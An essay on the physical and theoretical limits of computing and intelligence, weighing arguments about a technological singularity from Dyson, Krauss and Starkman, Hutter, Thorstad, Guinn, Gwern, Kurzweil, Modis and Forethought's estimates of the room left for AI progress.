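The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1979 that life could go on thinking for ever with a finite supply of energy, by thinking more and more slowly. Krauss and Starkman set out his scheme in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* before criticising it. Dyson assumed that a mind depends on its structure rather than its material, so that a colder copy would have the same thoughts more slowly. The speed of thought is proportional to the temperature *T*, and the power it needs is proportional to *T*², so the energy needed for each thought falls in proportion to *T* as the mind cools.

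The simplest version fails because of waste heat. As a cold body's temperature *T* falls, the heat it produces falls as *T*², but the heat it can radiate falls as *T*³, so below some temperature it can't cool itself. Dyson's solution was for the mind to hibernate, radiating heat while it sleeps and staying awake for a fraction of the time proportional to *T*, which shrinks as it cools.

If the mind's temperature falls with time as *t*⁻ᵖ, its thinking per year falls as *t*⁻²ᵖ and its energy use per year as *t*⁻³ᵖ. When *p* is greater than 1/3 but no greater than 1/2, the mind can do an infinite amount of thinking with a finite amount of energy. For example, if *p* = 0.4, each time the mind's age grows 32-fold, it uses half of its remaining energy and has twice as many thoughts as it did during the previous 32-fold increase.

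This would give unlimited knowledge only if the mind could also keep enlarging its memory. Even if it could, its thought would slow down for ever in Dyson's scheme, which is nearly the opposite of a technological singularity.

Krauss and Starkman's main objection is that the temperature can't fall for ever in an accelerating universe. Once the mind has cooled to 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, each thought requires a fixed minimum amount of energy, so a finite supply allows only finitely many thoughts. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* also argues that the scheme fails even without acceleration. Hibernation needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and eventually breaks. A mind with finite memory also has to erase old data to think anything new. Krauss and Starkman allow that a mind might avoid erasure by reshuffling the same data for ever, but they don't count that as life.

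*The Beginning and the End* (2013) cites Dyson himself as saying that the scheme fails if the acceleration continues. It also reports his reply to the rest of the criticism, that the mind could be an analog computer instead of a digital one. An analog machine stores values in quantities that vary continuously, so it isn't confined to a fixed list of states. But noise limits how finely it can distinguish values, just as it limits the levels a radio receiver can tell apart. In an accelerating universe, the noise never falls below the level set by the horizon's temperature.

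Krauss and Starkman estimate that the energy supply could still, in principle, sustain beings with a metabolism like ours for more than 10⁵⁰ years.

### Waiting for a colder universe

A civilisation might also get more computing from its energy by saving it until the universe is colder. The cosmic background radiation is now at about 3 kelvin and cools as the universe expands. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculated that a joule could erase 10³⁰ times as many bits once the radiation had cooled to the temperature of the cosmological horizon, in about 1.4 trillion years. They suggested that we see no aliens because advanced civilisations may have gathered their resources early and become dormant until the universe is cold enough.

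Charles Bennett, who showed how to compute reversibly, wrote a rebuttal with Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel, *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019). They argue that a computer can dump its entropy into anything that is not yet in equilibrium, not just the background radiation. If a civilisation has a hot object and a cold one, an engine running between them can power the erasing of bits, and the entropy goes into the cold object. The number of bits it can erase depends only on how far the two objects start from a common temperature, not on the temperature of deep space, so the civilisation gains nothing by waiting for space to cool.

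The present universe is full of such differences, for example between hot stars and cold space. A civilisation that has used up the differences in its own matter can create another by enclosing some of the background radiation in an insulated box. It can then run an engine between the warmer matter and the colder radiation, putting the entropy into the box. It can repeat this as long as it finds more matter to build with. Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting helps only after the civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every difference within it. From then on it has to release its entropy into the open background, and they agree with Sandberg and colleagues that waiting is useful at this stage. The heat left in the exhausted matter can power a number of erasures roughly proportional to 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature of the background at the time.

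Whichever side is right, the gain is finite. A factor of 10³⁰ is about 100 doublings, or one every 14 billion years if spread over 1.4 trillion years. That is roughly one doubling per present age of the universe. Waiting might increase the total amount of computing, but it can't keep exponential growth going at any speed people would notice.

### Turning inward

The futurist John Smart expects advanced civilisations to shrink instead of spreading. In his transcension hypothesis, they move into smaller, denser and more efficient computers until these approach the density of black holes. That would avoid both the long delays between stars and the 3/*t* limit on gathering matter.

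However, compressing a computer doesn't raise its total number of operations per second, as Lloyd's black-hole computer shows. A computer with the mass of the Sun could perform at most about 10⁸¹ operations per second. If performance doubled every year, starting from that of a one-kilogram accelerator, it would reach this limit in about 220 years.

Smart's idea therefore does not support reading (b), but it fits reading (c) well. A civilisation that stayed at home could still improve its computing by dozens of orders of magnitude, if anyone could build such machines. A black hole with the Sun's mass would be about six kilometres across, so if black holes can compute at all, light delay would hardly slow this one by human standards.

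### Faster light and other universes

Kurzweil expects intelligence to spread from the Earth until it fills the universe. He speculates that it might find a way to bend or get round the speed of light, and might colonise other universes. In that case, he suggests, intelligence could exceed "any specific finite level".

Faster travel would increase a civilisation's resources but not their growth rate, which is 3/*t* at any constant speed. A civilisation that spread at a thousand times the speed of light would have a billion times as much matter on any given date as one spreading at light speed. That is a one-off gain of 30 doublings, and after 300 years its resources would still be growing by only 1 per cent a year. To sustain yearly doubling by expansion alone, it would have to double its speed every three years, for ever.

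Access to other universes could, in theory, remove the limit on growth. If each could process 10¹²⁰ bits, a civilisation that had filled one and was still doubling every year would need a second universe after one year, about a thousand after ten years and about a million after twenty. Adding universes at a constant rate would produce only linear growth. The civilisation would also have to communicate with the new universes, or it would become several separate civilisations, each facing the original limits.

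Krauss and Starkman mention that someone might create "baby universes" with wormholes, black holes or colliding magnetic monopoles (hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole), and perhaps move information between regions that would otherwise be out of contact. They call these possibilities vastly more speculative than anything else they discuss. *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context* limits the information available in any connected region of finite size, but only if the region has "trivial topology", which excludes shortcuts such as wormholes.

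Even if all this worked, intelligence could eventually exceed every finite level and still be finite on every date. Kurzweil's speculation would rescue reading (b), but it wouldn't establish reading (a), infinite intelligence at a particular time.

### Physics nobody knows yet

The remaining reply is that the laws that set these limits may be wrong. The physicist David Deutsch made the best-known case for unlimited progress in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people can achieve anything the laws of physics don't forbid, if they find out how, and that the growth of knowledge has no natural end. In his view, knowledge consists of explanations, which people improve by guessing and criticising. He thinks it is a mistake to predict the distant future from present theories, because future knowledge will include things nobody can yet imagine.

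An explanation can improve without getting longer, so Deutsch's kind of progress doesn't need more memory at every step. But a machine with a finite memory eventually runs out of new states, so endless knowledge needs endless memory and an endless supply of energy or matter. Deutsch suggests that future people might draw on dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of the universe. Krauss and Starkman argue that nobody can turn dark energy into useful work if it is a cosmological constant, a fixed energy in empty space. Physicists don't know for certain that it is constant, so Deutsch's suggestion remains open.

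Sandberg and Manheim accept that they can't refute the appeal to unknown physics, and they give it a very small but non-zero probability. They doubt it for two reasons. First, new theories usually build on old ones, as when Einstein explained gravity in a new way without abolishing it. Second, new theories have tightened the limits more often than they have loosened them. Newton's physics had no top speed, but relativity introduced one and later revisions have kept it. The second law of thermodynamics has also survived the change from classical to quantum physics. The discovery in 1998 that the universe's expansion is accelerating made the outlook worse, because it ruled out Dyson's scheme unless the acceleration stops.

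An estimate of a physical limit can be too low if it considers only known mechanisms. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin estimated that the Sun could shine for only some tens of millions of years, because he knew of no better energy source than gravity. Nuclear fusion raised the figure to about ten billion years. Estimates such as Lloyd's 10⁴⁰ operations per second for cold matter could be too low for the same reason. The speed of light and the second law of thermodynamics are harder to escape, since they apply to every mechanism, including fusion and any still unknown.

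A higher ceiling would only postpone the end of exponential growth. Reading (b) could hold only if a discovery removed the ceiling, and reading (a) would also require the discovery to let machines complete infinitely many rounds of improvement in a finite time.

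## Whether a limit on computing is a limit on intelligence

The physical limits apply to operations, bits, heat and signals. To derive a limit on intelligence from them, a critic needs a further premise, because a machine might become more intelligent by using the same hardware better.

A limit on computing does imply some limit on intelligence. A computer with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ starting states, so it can run only a finite number of different programs. On any test that gives each program a finite score, one of those programs gets the highest score. Once engineers have found it, they can raise the score only with a larger or faster computer, and physics limits both size and speed. This rules out reading (a), infinite intelligence at a finite date, for any such test. But the argument doesn't show how high the best score would be, and reading (c), a very large rise that later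 levels off, depends on that.

### Faster minds and better minds

The most direct effect of more computing power is speed. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter argued that speed could explode without an explosion in intelligence. He imagined a society of minds that run as software in a virtual world, and asked what would happen if the computers running it kept getting faster.

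If the extra computing power speeds up everything in the virtual world equally, including its inhabitants' thinking, they notice no change unless they can see outside, where events seem to slow down. If computing power grew hyperbolically, they could live through an endless future in a finite time by our clocks without becoming any more intelligent.

If the extra computing power goes into adding inhabitants instead, each of them stays about as intelligent as before. A larger society would produce more inventions per year, and might count as a single, more intelligent being, much as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant. But Hutter saw no clear relation between the number of people making a decision and the quality of the result.

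Designers could also speed up a mind without speeding up its surroundings. The mind could then think longer about each observation and should make better decisions. But it would receive less information per hour of its own time, because sensors deliver data at a limited rate. Hutter thought there might be a limit to what even a very fast mind can do with limited data.

Humans outside would have trouble recognising any of this as intelligence. They could record events in the virtual world and replay them slowly. But if that world ran a million times faster than the one outside, everything that happened there in one outside day would take about 2,700 years to watch at human speed. Its data might also look like random noise, as all perfectly compressed data does. Hutter concluded that an intelligence explosion could happen without anyone observing it, because the inhabitants would feel nothing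 unusual and the outsiders would be unable to follow events.

Hutter's view matches reading (c). He expected the laws of physics to prevent infinite growth, but thought today's computers are so far from the limits that turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would still reasonably approximate a true singularity. He also considered an intelligence explosion on a fixed amount of computing power implausible, even with better algorithms. Forethought's estimate of 20 to 53 further doublings in software efficiency suggests otherwise.

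### Whether intelligence has a maximum

If noughts and crosses were the only task, intelligence would have an obvious maximum, because nobody can improve on perfect play. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by brute force takes much more computing. The game has roughly 10⁴⁵ legal positions. Storing the correct result for each at Lloyd's density of one bit per atomic nucleus would take about a thousandth of the Moon's mass. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far more than the 10¹²⁰ bits that Krauss and Starkman think a civilisation could ever process. Finding perfect play in Go would therefore require a method that avoids examining nearly all the positions.

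For intelligence in general, Hutter uses a definition that he developed with the AI researcher Shane Legg: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. As a formula,

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. *V* measures how well the agent does in that environment on a scale from 0 to 1, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives simpler ones more weight. The total lies between 0 and 1. An ideal agent called AIXI achieves the highest possible value. It considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the best expected result. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but a more powerful computer can approximate it more closely.

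On this definition, intelligence would have a maximum even if computers had no physical limits. Hutter gives two reasons why this may not rule out an intelligence explosion. First, the result depends on the scale, as it did for the average time between failures. If perfect chess scores 1 and a program's score at time *t* is *t*, the same improvement measured as 1/(1 − *t*) becomes infinite at *t* = 1. Hutter finds the original scale more natural for chess, but he leaves open whether intelligence in the real world, which is far richer than chess, has a natural upper bound. Second, a tiny advantage near the top of the scale may decide who survives or holds power, just as a fraction of a second can decide a race.

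The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) made a more general case in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. His "limits of intelligence" argument starts from physical laws and adds limits that emerge from complex systems, such as Dunbar's number, an estimate based on primate brains that human social groups can sustain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. Walsh suggested that intelligence may have similar limits. He saw no reason to think humans are close to them, but little reason to assume they are far above us. He expected superhuman machine intelligence within 30 or 40 years but doubted that it would then grow exponentially.

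Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, accepts the physical bounds. He cites Bremermann, Bekenstein, Lloyd and Krauss, and holds that no future type of hardware will overcome such limits. He disagrees with Walsh about how far away the limits are. If they are too far away for machines to reach in practice, he argues, people will still see what looks like an intelligence explosion. Lloyd's limit supports him on computing speed, since it allows about 119 more doublings per kilogram. Yampolskiy also suggests, though his main reply doesn't depend on it, that physical constants might change faster than machines improve, so that machines never reach the limits. He gives no estimate of how fast the constants would have to change.

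### Lower ceilings

Machines may stop improving long before they reach the limits set by physics. Ord lists six ceilings at which an intelligence explosion could level off. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. It would have to run experiments to learn about the world, it could lose a game whose rules favoured its opponent, and it could not predict some chaotic systems or some other agents. The second highest is the most intelligence that the available matter and energy can support. A civilisation confined to the solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and reaching the others takes a very long time.

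The other four depend on technology. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be much less intelligent than the best program for the same hardware. Training data may lack information that people never put into words. The system that starts the process may have weaknesses that halt it early.

Ord warns against assuming that an intelligence explosion would continue until it reached perfect rationality. Even with unlimited computing, a system might stay below the lower ceilings. Much recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and Ord notes that performance may level off on tasks where it can't. Kurzweil expects new methods to appear whenever a technology is exhausted, and such methods might remove any of these four ceilings, but each ceiling would remain until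 somebody found the method that removed it.

### What exponential computing has bought

How much intelligence could be gained before computing reaches its physical limits depends on how much performance improves with added computing. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that exponential growth in computing has brought linear gains at best. He relies on a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that performance improved only linearly with exponential growth in computing in each of the areas they studied, namely chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs.

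Thorstad adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in 50 years. He considers this implausible and asks anyone who believes it to explain what kind of intelligence they mean.

Whether progress looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it. A chart from Princeton CITP shows chess programs' Elo ratings rising almost in a straight line for more than 30 years, but Elo is logarithmic, and every 100 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about 1.8. Walsh, though a critic of the singularity, makes the same point about intelligence in general.

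Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure that has consistently grown exponentially. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts, is now a candidate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is a 61-fold rise in 29 months, or about 49-fold if GPT-5's figure is cut by 20 per cent, the largest correction METR later made to recent models. At the 4.2-fold yearly growth that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed, the largest training runs would have grown about 32-fold in the same period. The horizon therefore seems to have grown at least as fast as training computation.

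This comparison is rough, because better algorithms and longer computation at the time of use also contributed. It still shows that gains are not always linear. But the logarithm of the time horizon has risen roughly linearly, so a sceptic could use that scale to reach Thorstad's conclusion again.

Scaling laws relate a model's prediction error to the resources used in training, and the error falls as a power of the computing used. If the exponent is 0.05, for example, halving the error takes about a million times as much computing. But a small fall in error may greatly increase what a model can do, so the law doesn't determine how much intelligence more computing adds.

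Suppose Thorstad is right, and that each doubling of computing adds one equal step of intelligence. The growth in transistors from 1972 to 2022 would then have added 25 steps. A billionfold increase, the multiple in Kurzweil's forecast for 2045, would add 30, so reading (c) would be much less dramatic than "billionfold" suggests. But the physical ceiling on speed per kilogram would still leave room for 119 steps, nearly five times as many as from 1972 to 2022.

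### Whether harder research prevents an explosion

An intelligence explosion depends most on how quickly machines can improve their successors. Thorstad's evidence on this doesn't require a scale for intelligence. Keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts about every two years, took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He argues that even slowly diminishing returns become a serious obstacle when they compound over many rounds of improvement.

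A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper replied that progress can still accelerate, provided that AI research output grows faster than the difficulty. By Thorstad's own figures, the work needed for each doubling rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings, or roughly 14 per cent per doubling. If AI systems did that work and ran on the improved chips, each doubling could double the research effort available, which would far outweigh the added difficulty.

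The comparison leaves out duplicated work. It also leaves out factories and experiments, which could set a minimum time per round. In Thorstad's example, if nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't speed up, the whole process is only ten times faster.

In Walsh's stricter version of diminishing returns, each generation improves by half as much as the one before, so the total gain is finite. Yampolskiy answers with the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, which has no finite total. But the sum takes about 10⁴³ terms to reach 100. At one round of improvement per nanosecond, that would take more than 10²⁶ years, so an unlimited total can still be of no practical use.

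### How far ahead a machine can predict

Some critics measure intelligence by what it achieves in the world. In *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, Curry Guinn (2020) argued that the main purpose of cognition is to predict the future and plan for it, and that exponentially more knowledge may extend a forecast only linearly. This is because tiny errors in the starting data grow exponentially in a chaotic system, even when the system follows exact rules.

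Guinn's example is an object whose position *x*, in metres, changes every second according to the rule

*x*ₜ = *x*ₜ₋₁² − 1.9.

Starting from 0.5, the position jumps around between −2 and 2 without ever repeating. A forecaster who knows the exact starting point can calculate every later position. If the starting point is off by 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the size of an atom, the forecast fails after 49 seconds. Measuring the starting point a million times more precisely extends the forecast to 74 seconds.

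On average, if the initial error is ε and the forecast becomes useless at an error of Δ, the forecast lasts about

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε),

where λ is the rate at which errors grow. Making ε ten times smaller always adds the same time, (ln 10)/λ. In Guinn's example, six tenfold gains added 25 seconds, or about 4 seconds each. Even measuring to 10⁻³⁵ metres, roughly the smallest length that Guinn thinks physics permits, would extend the forecast to only about two and a half minutes. A similar test with three bodies moving under gravity gave 1,865 seconds at atomic precision and 10,394 at 10⁻³⁵ metres. Guinn also cites research that puts the limit for local weather forecasts at 15 or 16 days, whoever makes them.

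This is a limit on intelligence that faster computers don't remove, but it applies less widely than Guinn suggests. Much useful work, such as designing a chip or proving a theorem, doesn't require forecasting a chaotic system. A machine can also intervene in a system instead of forecasting it. Freeman Dyson summed up an idea of von Neumann's as predicting the stable processes and controlling the unstable ones. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather.

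In Guinn's second test, the chess program Stockfish searched repeatedly for the best move in 100 half-finished games, examining more positions each time. Beyond about half a million positions, doubling the number changed the chosen move only about 5 per cent of the time. Searching a billion positions found one of the best moves no more often than searching eight million.

The returns diminish strongly, but only above the human level, since Stockfish already beats the best human players when it searches eight million positions. They also apply to only one program. Guinn notes that DeepMind's AlphaZero, which uses a neural network, decisively won a 1,000-game match against Stockfish. He also concedes that slightly better predictions can be worth a great deal. A program that predicts the stock market five seconds ahead of its rivals can dominate trading, and a player who finds a better move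 5 per cent of the time, and never a worse one, wins 60 to 70 per cent of games.

### Whether hard problems stop a runaway

Computational complexity theory studies how quickly the work grows as a problem gets larger. Ramez Naam used it to argue against a sudden intelligence explosion, in two posts that Gwern Branwen quotes and criticises in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam pointed out that simulating molecules is still hard, even though computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s, because the work rises steeply with the size of the molecule. He thought designing minds is probably similar. If designing a mind of intelligence *N* takes work proportional to *N*², an AI twice as intelligent as its makers can't necessarily design a successor twice as intelligent as itself.

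One of Naam's readers modeled this in a spreadsheet. A mind of level 1 designs a mind of level 2 in one round. If designing a mind of level *N* takes work proportional to *N*², the level-2 mind can do twice as much work in a round as its maker, but this raises the achievable level only by a factor of √2, to 2.83. The next two rounds reach 3.36 and 3.67, and the sequence approaches 4 without passing it.

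Gwern objects that the ceiling comes from giving every generation the same amount of computation. A mind at level 4 could keep working for four rounds, until it had finished a design for level 8. The table compares the two assumptions for several degrees of difficulty.

| Work to design a mind of level *N* | Ceiling if every design takes one round | Rounds to reach level 1,024 if designs can take longer |
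|---|---|---|
| *N* | none | 10 |
| *N*² | 4 | 1,023 |
| *N*³ | 2.8 | about 350,000 |
| eᴺ | 3.1 | more than 10⁴⁰⁰ |

Naam is right that none of the last three cases produces a runaway on fixed hardware. With *N*², intelligence grows only linearly, but it keeps growing, and more hardware would speed it up if the machines could divide the work. Only exponential difficulty keeps level 1,024 permanently out of reach, and nobody has shown that the difficulty of designing minds grows exponentially.

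Gwern also denies that machines need exact solutions to the hardest problems. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, and every known exact method takes exponentially long in the worst case. Even so, researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a route through 1.9 million that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. A machine can also use random methods, specialise in the cases that occur in practice, or change the problem. For example, warehouse owners paint lines on the floor so that robots don't need good vision.

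Small advantages also accumulate. Magnus Carlsen's peak Elo rating was about 2,882, and the chess program Komodo was rated 3,358 in 2016. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94 per cent in a single game against him. If Komodo had that chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

Walsh points out that faster hardware can't solve undecidable problems, because no general method for solving them exists. Yampolskiy agrees, but replies that a machine doesn't have to solve them to be superintelligent. Humans can't solve them either, so complexity theory gives no reason to think the limit on machine intelligence is near human ability.

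### How much room there is above humans

Nobody knows how far humans are from the maximum possible intelligence. Hutter doubted that we are already close to it but couldn't rule it out, since behaviour that looks irrational often makes sense once an observer knows the goal behind it. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, and he saw no good argument that the series ends near us.

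Gwern's comparison of animal brains supports this. A house mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. Each additional neuron seems to add less than the one before, since a cat isn't obviously ten times as clever as a mouse. Yet humans, with about 113 times as many neurons as a cat, went to the Moon. That difference is fewer than seven doublings, though the brains also differ in structure. A modest multiple of the brain's computing power, if well organised, might therefore make a large difference.

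The evidence leaves reading (c) open. Reading (b), endless exponential growth, fails on any scale that gives a finite machine a finite score, because the score can't keep rising without unlimited hardware.

A limit on intelligence at exactly the human level wouldn't rule out a technological singularity. Gwern notes that if people could run human minds as software, they could copy them onto as much hardware as they had. Using Kurzweil's figure for the brain's computing power, the computing power he forecasts for 2045 could run a billion minds for every person alive in 2005. The world could then change too fast for unaided humans to follow, even if no single mind were more intelligent than the cleverest person.

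## How far present technology is from the limits

Futurists rarely deny that computing has physical limits. They usually argue that the limits are too far off to matter. In a 2007 talk, Kurzweil called them "not very limiting" and claimed that a cubic inch of carbon nanotube circuits would have 100 billion times the computing power needed to simulate a human brain, and that even this would not be the ultimate limit. He also had to explain how engineers would get that far, because every known way of building computers stops improving long before it reaches the physical limits.

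### A chain of S-curves

Kurzweil accepts that no single technology can grow exponentially forever. Rabbits in Australia multiplied until they had eaten the foliage, and he thinks every method of computing reaches a similar limit. But as a method nears its limit, he argues, researchers come under pressure to find the next one, so a series of S-curves adds up to one long exponential. He counts five methods so far: the electromechanical machines of the 1890 American census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Manufacturers shrank vacuum tubes every year until they could shrink them no further, and then the transistor, a different kind of device, replaced them.

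In his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil again argues that computing will keep getting exponentially cheaper after transistors reach their physical limits. By the book's figures, the amount of computing a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation, grew about 11,200-fold in the roughly 18 years after 2005. That is 13.5 doublings, or one every 16 months.

These figures fit ordinary exponential growth better than the double exponential Kurzweil inferred in 2001. In 2007 he said that the power of information technology doubled every year. Eighteen yearly doublings would have made computing about 260,000 times cheaper, which is 23 times the improvement he now reports. A double exponential would have made it cheaper still. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* estimates that $1,000 in 2023 bought about a hundredth of the computing Kurzweil had forecast.

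The sixth method, which Kurzweil (2007) expected to be three-dimensional molecular computing, is also late. He said that a nanotube-based circuit would reach the market the following year, but AI still runs on silicon chips. Kressel writes in an OECD chapter that shrinking transistors is clearly reaching an end as a way to improve chips, but that electronic systems are still improving by other means, including three-dimensional designs. Kurzweil was therefore partly right about the third dimension, but not about the material. Engineers have successfully replaced the technology five times, but we can't tell from this how many more replacements exist.

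### Modis's objection

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis thinks the chain itself must level off. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argued that natural growth always follows an S-curve, because its rate depends both on how much has already grown and on how much room is left. When an S-curve reaches 13 per cent of its ceiling, it differs by 15 per cent from the exponential it first resembled, a gap Modis thought most people would notice. Only about a sevenfold rise then remains.

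Modis also argued that a process that has reached less than a tenth of its ceiling can't yet have a serious effect on society. Kurzweil believed that several technologies were about to have such an effect, so Modis concluded that they could grow at most about 14-fold more.

That conclusion depends on the seedling rule. If a trend hasn't visibly bent, the ceiling must be at least seven times the present level, but it could be a million times higher. Computing has already broken the rule, since at Kurzweil's rate of one doubling every 16 months, the computing a dollar buys rose about 300-fold between 2012 and 2023.

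Modis answered the argument about the chain of S-curves by saying that successive S-curves form a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Each technology inside it lasts longest around the middle and for a shorter time towards the end, so he took shrinking product lifetimes as a sign that the whole process is nearing its end. He applied this to Microsoft Windows, where Windows XP had lasted longest before a successor replaced it and the next two versions lasted little more than half as long. He estimated that Windows was between 69 and 80 per cent exhausted and would stop growing by the late 2020s.

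The table compares some of his 2012 forecasts with what happened.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | Less than an eightfold rise before levelling off | About a 25-fold rise by 2022 |
| Internet use outside the US and EU | From 18% to 33% of people in ten years | Around 60% by 2022 |
| Time between versions of Windows | Shorter after Windows XP | Windows 10 lasted six years, longer than XP |
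| Next great milestone in history | 2033 | Modis counts AI as the milestone, in 2023 |

The chip comparison is a rough one between Intel's largest processor of 2012, with about 3 billion transistors, and Nvidia's H100, with 80 billion. The Internet figure comes from the International Telecommunication Union's worldwide estimates. Modis did expect a second wave of Internet growth in poorer countries, but only after about a decade of slow growth.

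His method has worked elsewhere. He fitted an S-curve to American AIDS deaths up to 1988 and predicted that they would level off at 2.3 per cent of all deaths. The figures followed the curve until they began to fall after 1995.

### One data set, two futures

Kurzweil used Modis's milestones to argue for the singularity. Modis had collected 302 turning points, from the big bang to the Internet, and grouped them into 28 clusters. Kurzweil told critics that the points came from many independent lists, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and Carl Sagan's cosmic calendar, so he couldn't have picked them to fit a line. Modis was more cautious, counting only 12 of his 15 lists as independent. Of the other three, he had supplied the dates for one himself, another contained his own guesses, and the third came from an assignment that a biology professor had set a class.

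To turn dates into a growth curve, Modis assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and that a milestone's importance was the change it brought multiplied by the time until the next one. The change is then inversely proportional to that time. An exponential fit predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, then one every six days by 2022, and infinite change less than a year later. The gaps between milestones shrink so fast that their total is finite, as in Chalmers's series of doublings. An S-curve fit predicted the next milestones in 2033, 2078 and 2146.

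Modis (2020) pointed out in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the exponential forecast's first three milestones had appeared. But in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counted the arrival of AI in 2023 as the milestone he had expected in 2033. It came 28 years after the Internet cluster. The exponential had predicted a gap of 14 years and the S-curve 38, so the actual gap was slightly closer to the S-curve's prediction.

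The previous gap was 45 years, so by Modis's dates the milestones are still arriving faster. His 2012 fit put the peak of change in the mid-1990s, and his 2025 fit moves it closer to 2023. He now expects the next milestone in 2050–2052. The slowdown is therefore still a forecast, and it depends on his judgement that AI ranks with the printing press and nuclear energy.

Modis himself suggested another explanation, that people remember recent events better than distant ones. This would make milestones seem to crowd together even if history weren't accelerating. He thinks this bias matters less for a short list of the greatest events.

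### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

Suppose a technology has grown exponentially to a level of 100, and measurements are accurate to within 5 per cent. The table shows three S-curves with the same early growth but very different ceilings.

| Ceiling | Level now | Level after ten more doublings of the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 95.2 | 1,960 |
| 20,000 | 99.5 | 16,700 |
| 2 million | 100.0 | 97,400 |
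| None | 100 | 102,400 |

Today's measurements can't distinguish the four cases, even though the cases will later differ more than 50-fold. While growth is still far below the ceiling, an S-curve falls below its exponential by a fraction roughly equal to the present level divided by the ceiling. A measurement error of 5 per cent therefore hides any ceiling more than about 20 times the present level. Even nearly a century of data may not be enough to tell the two curves apart. Modis found that an exponential fitted total American oil production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve did.

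World population is an even clearer example. Modis fitted an S-curve to data since 1950 and got about 9 billion people in 2040. For his earlier paper, he fitted one to the years 0 to 2000 and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people in the year 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent. Even the lower end of that range is nearly 50 times the other forecast. The uncertainty estimate leaves out the largest source of error, which is the assumption that a single S-curve describes the whole period.

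*The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* has a similar problem. It fits the growth of complexity on Earth with a curve that becomes infinite around 2027, but treats that date as the point where acceleration gives way to slower growth, not as the start of an explosion. The fit can't show how high growth will go afterwards, whereas an engineering estimate can at least start from what limits the machines.

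### Estimates of the remaining room

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) adds up the possible gains from software, chip technology and chip production. It measures them in effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. Forethought describes the work as a rough research note with uncertain methods.

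A human brain performs an estimated 10²⁴ operations during a lifetime of learning, and Forethought assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. If each training operation were as useful as one of the brain's, software could improve 100,000-fold before it learned as efficiently as a person. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's might multiply that by a further 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, for a total improvement of 10⁹ to 10¹⁵, with a midpoint of 10¹² on a logarithmic scale.

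The estimate depends heavily on which AI system counts as the brain's equal. If that system took only 10²⁷ operations to train, the room for improvement would be a hundred times smaller. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a forum post, argues that algorithms will probably reach their limits, just as chips are doing, but it also cites a 2020 OpenAI analysis that found no levelling off.

For chips, Forethought relies on *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI. They estimated the least energy that a chip built with CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors, could use for one operation on 4-bit numbers. Their estimate includes the energy for switching transistors and charging wires, and the energy lost when current leaks through transistors that should be off.

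Even for transistors alone, the estimated number of operations per joule is highly uncertain. Each switch might take between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and each operation might need between 30 and 3,000 switches. Together, these ranges imply between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule.

Wires are harder to improve. Sending one bit across a present-day chip takes about 600 femtojoules, four times as much as a 16-bit arithmetic operation. The charge a wire needs per centimetre has hardly changed in one or two decades, and better insulating materials could reduce it at most about fourfold. Ho and colleagues combined all three uses of energy and arrived at a limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023.

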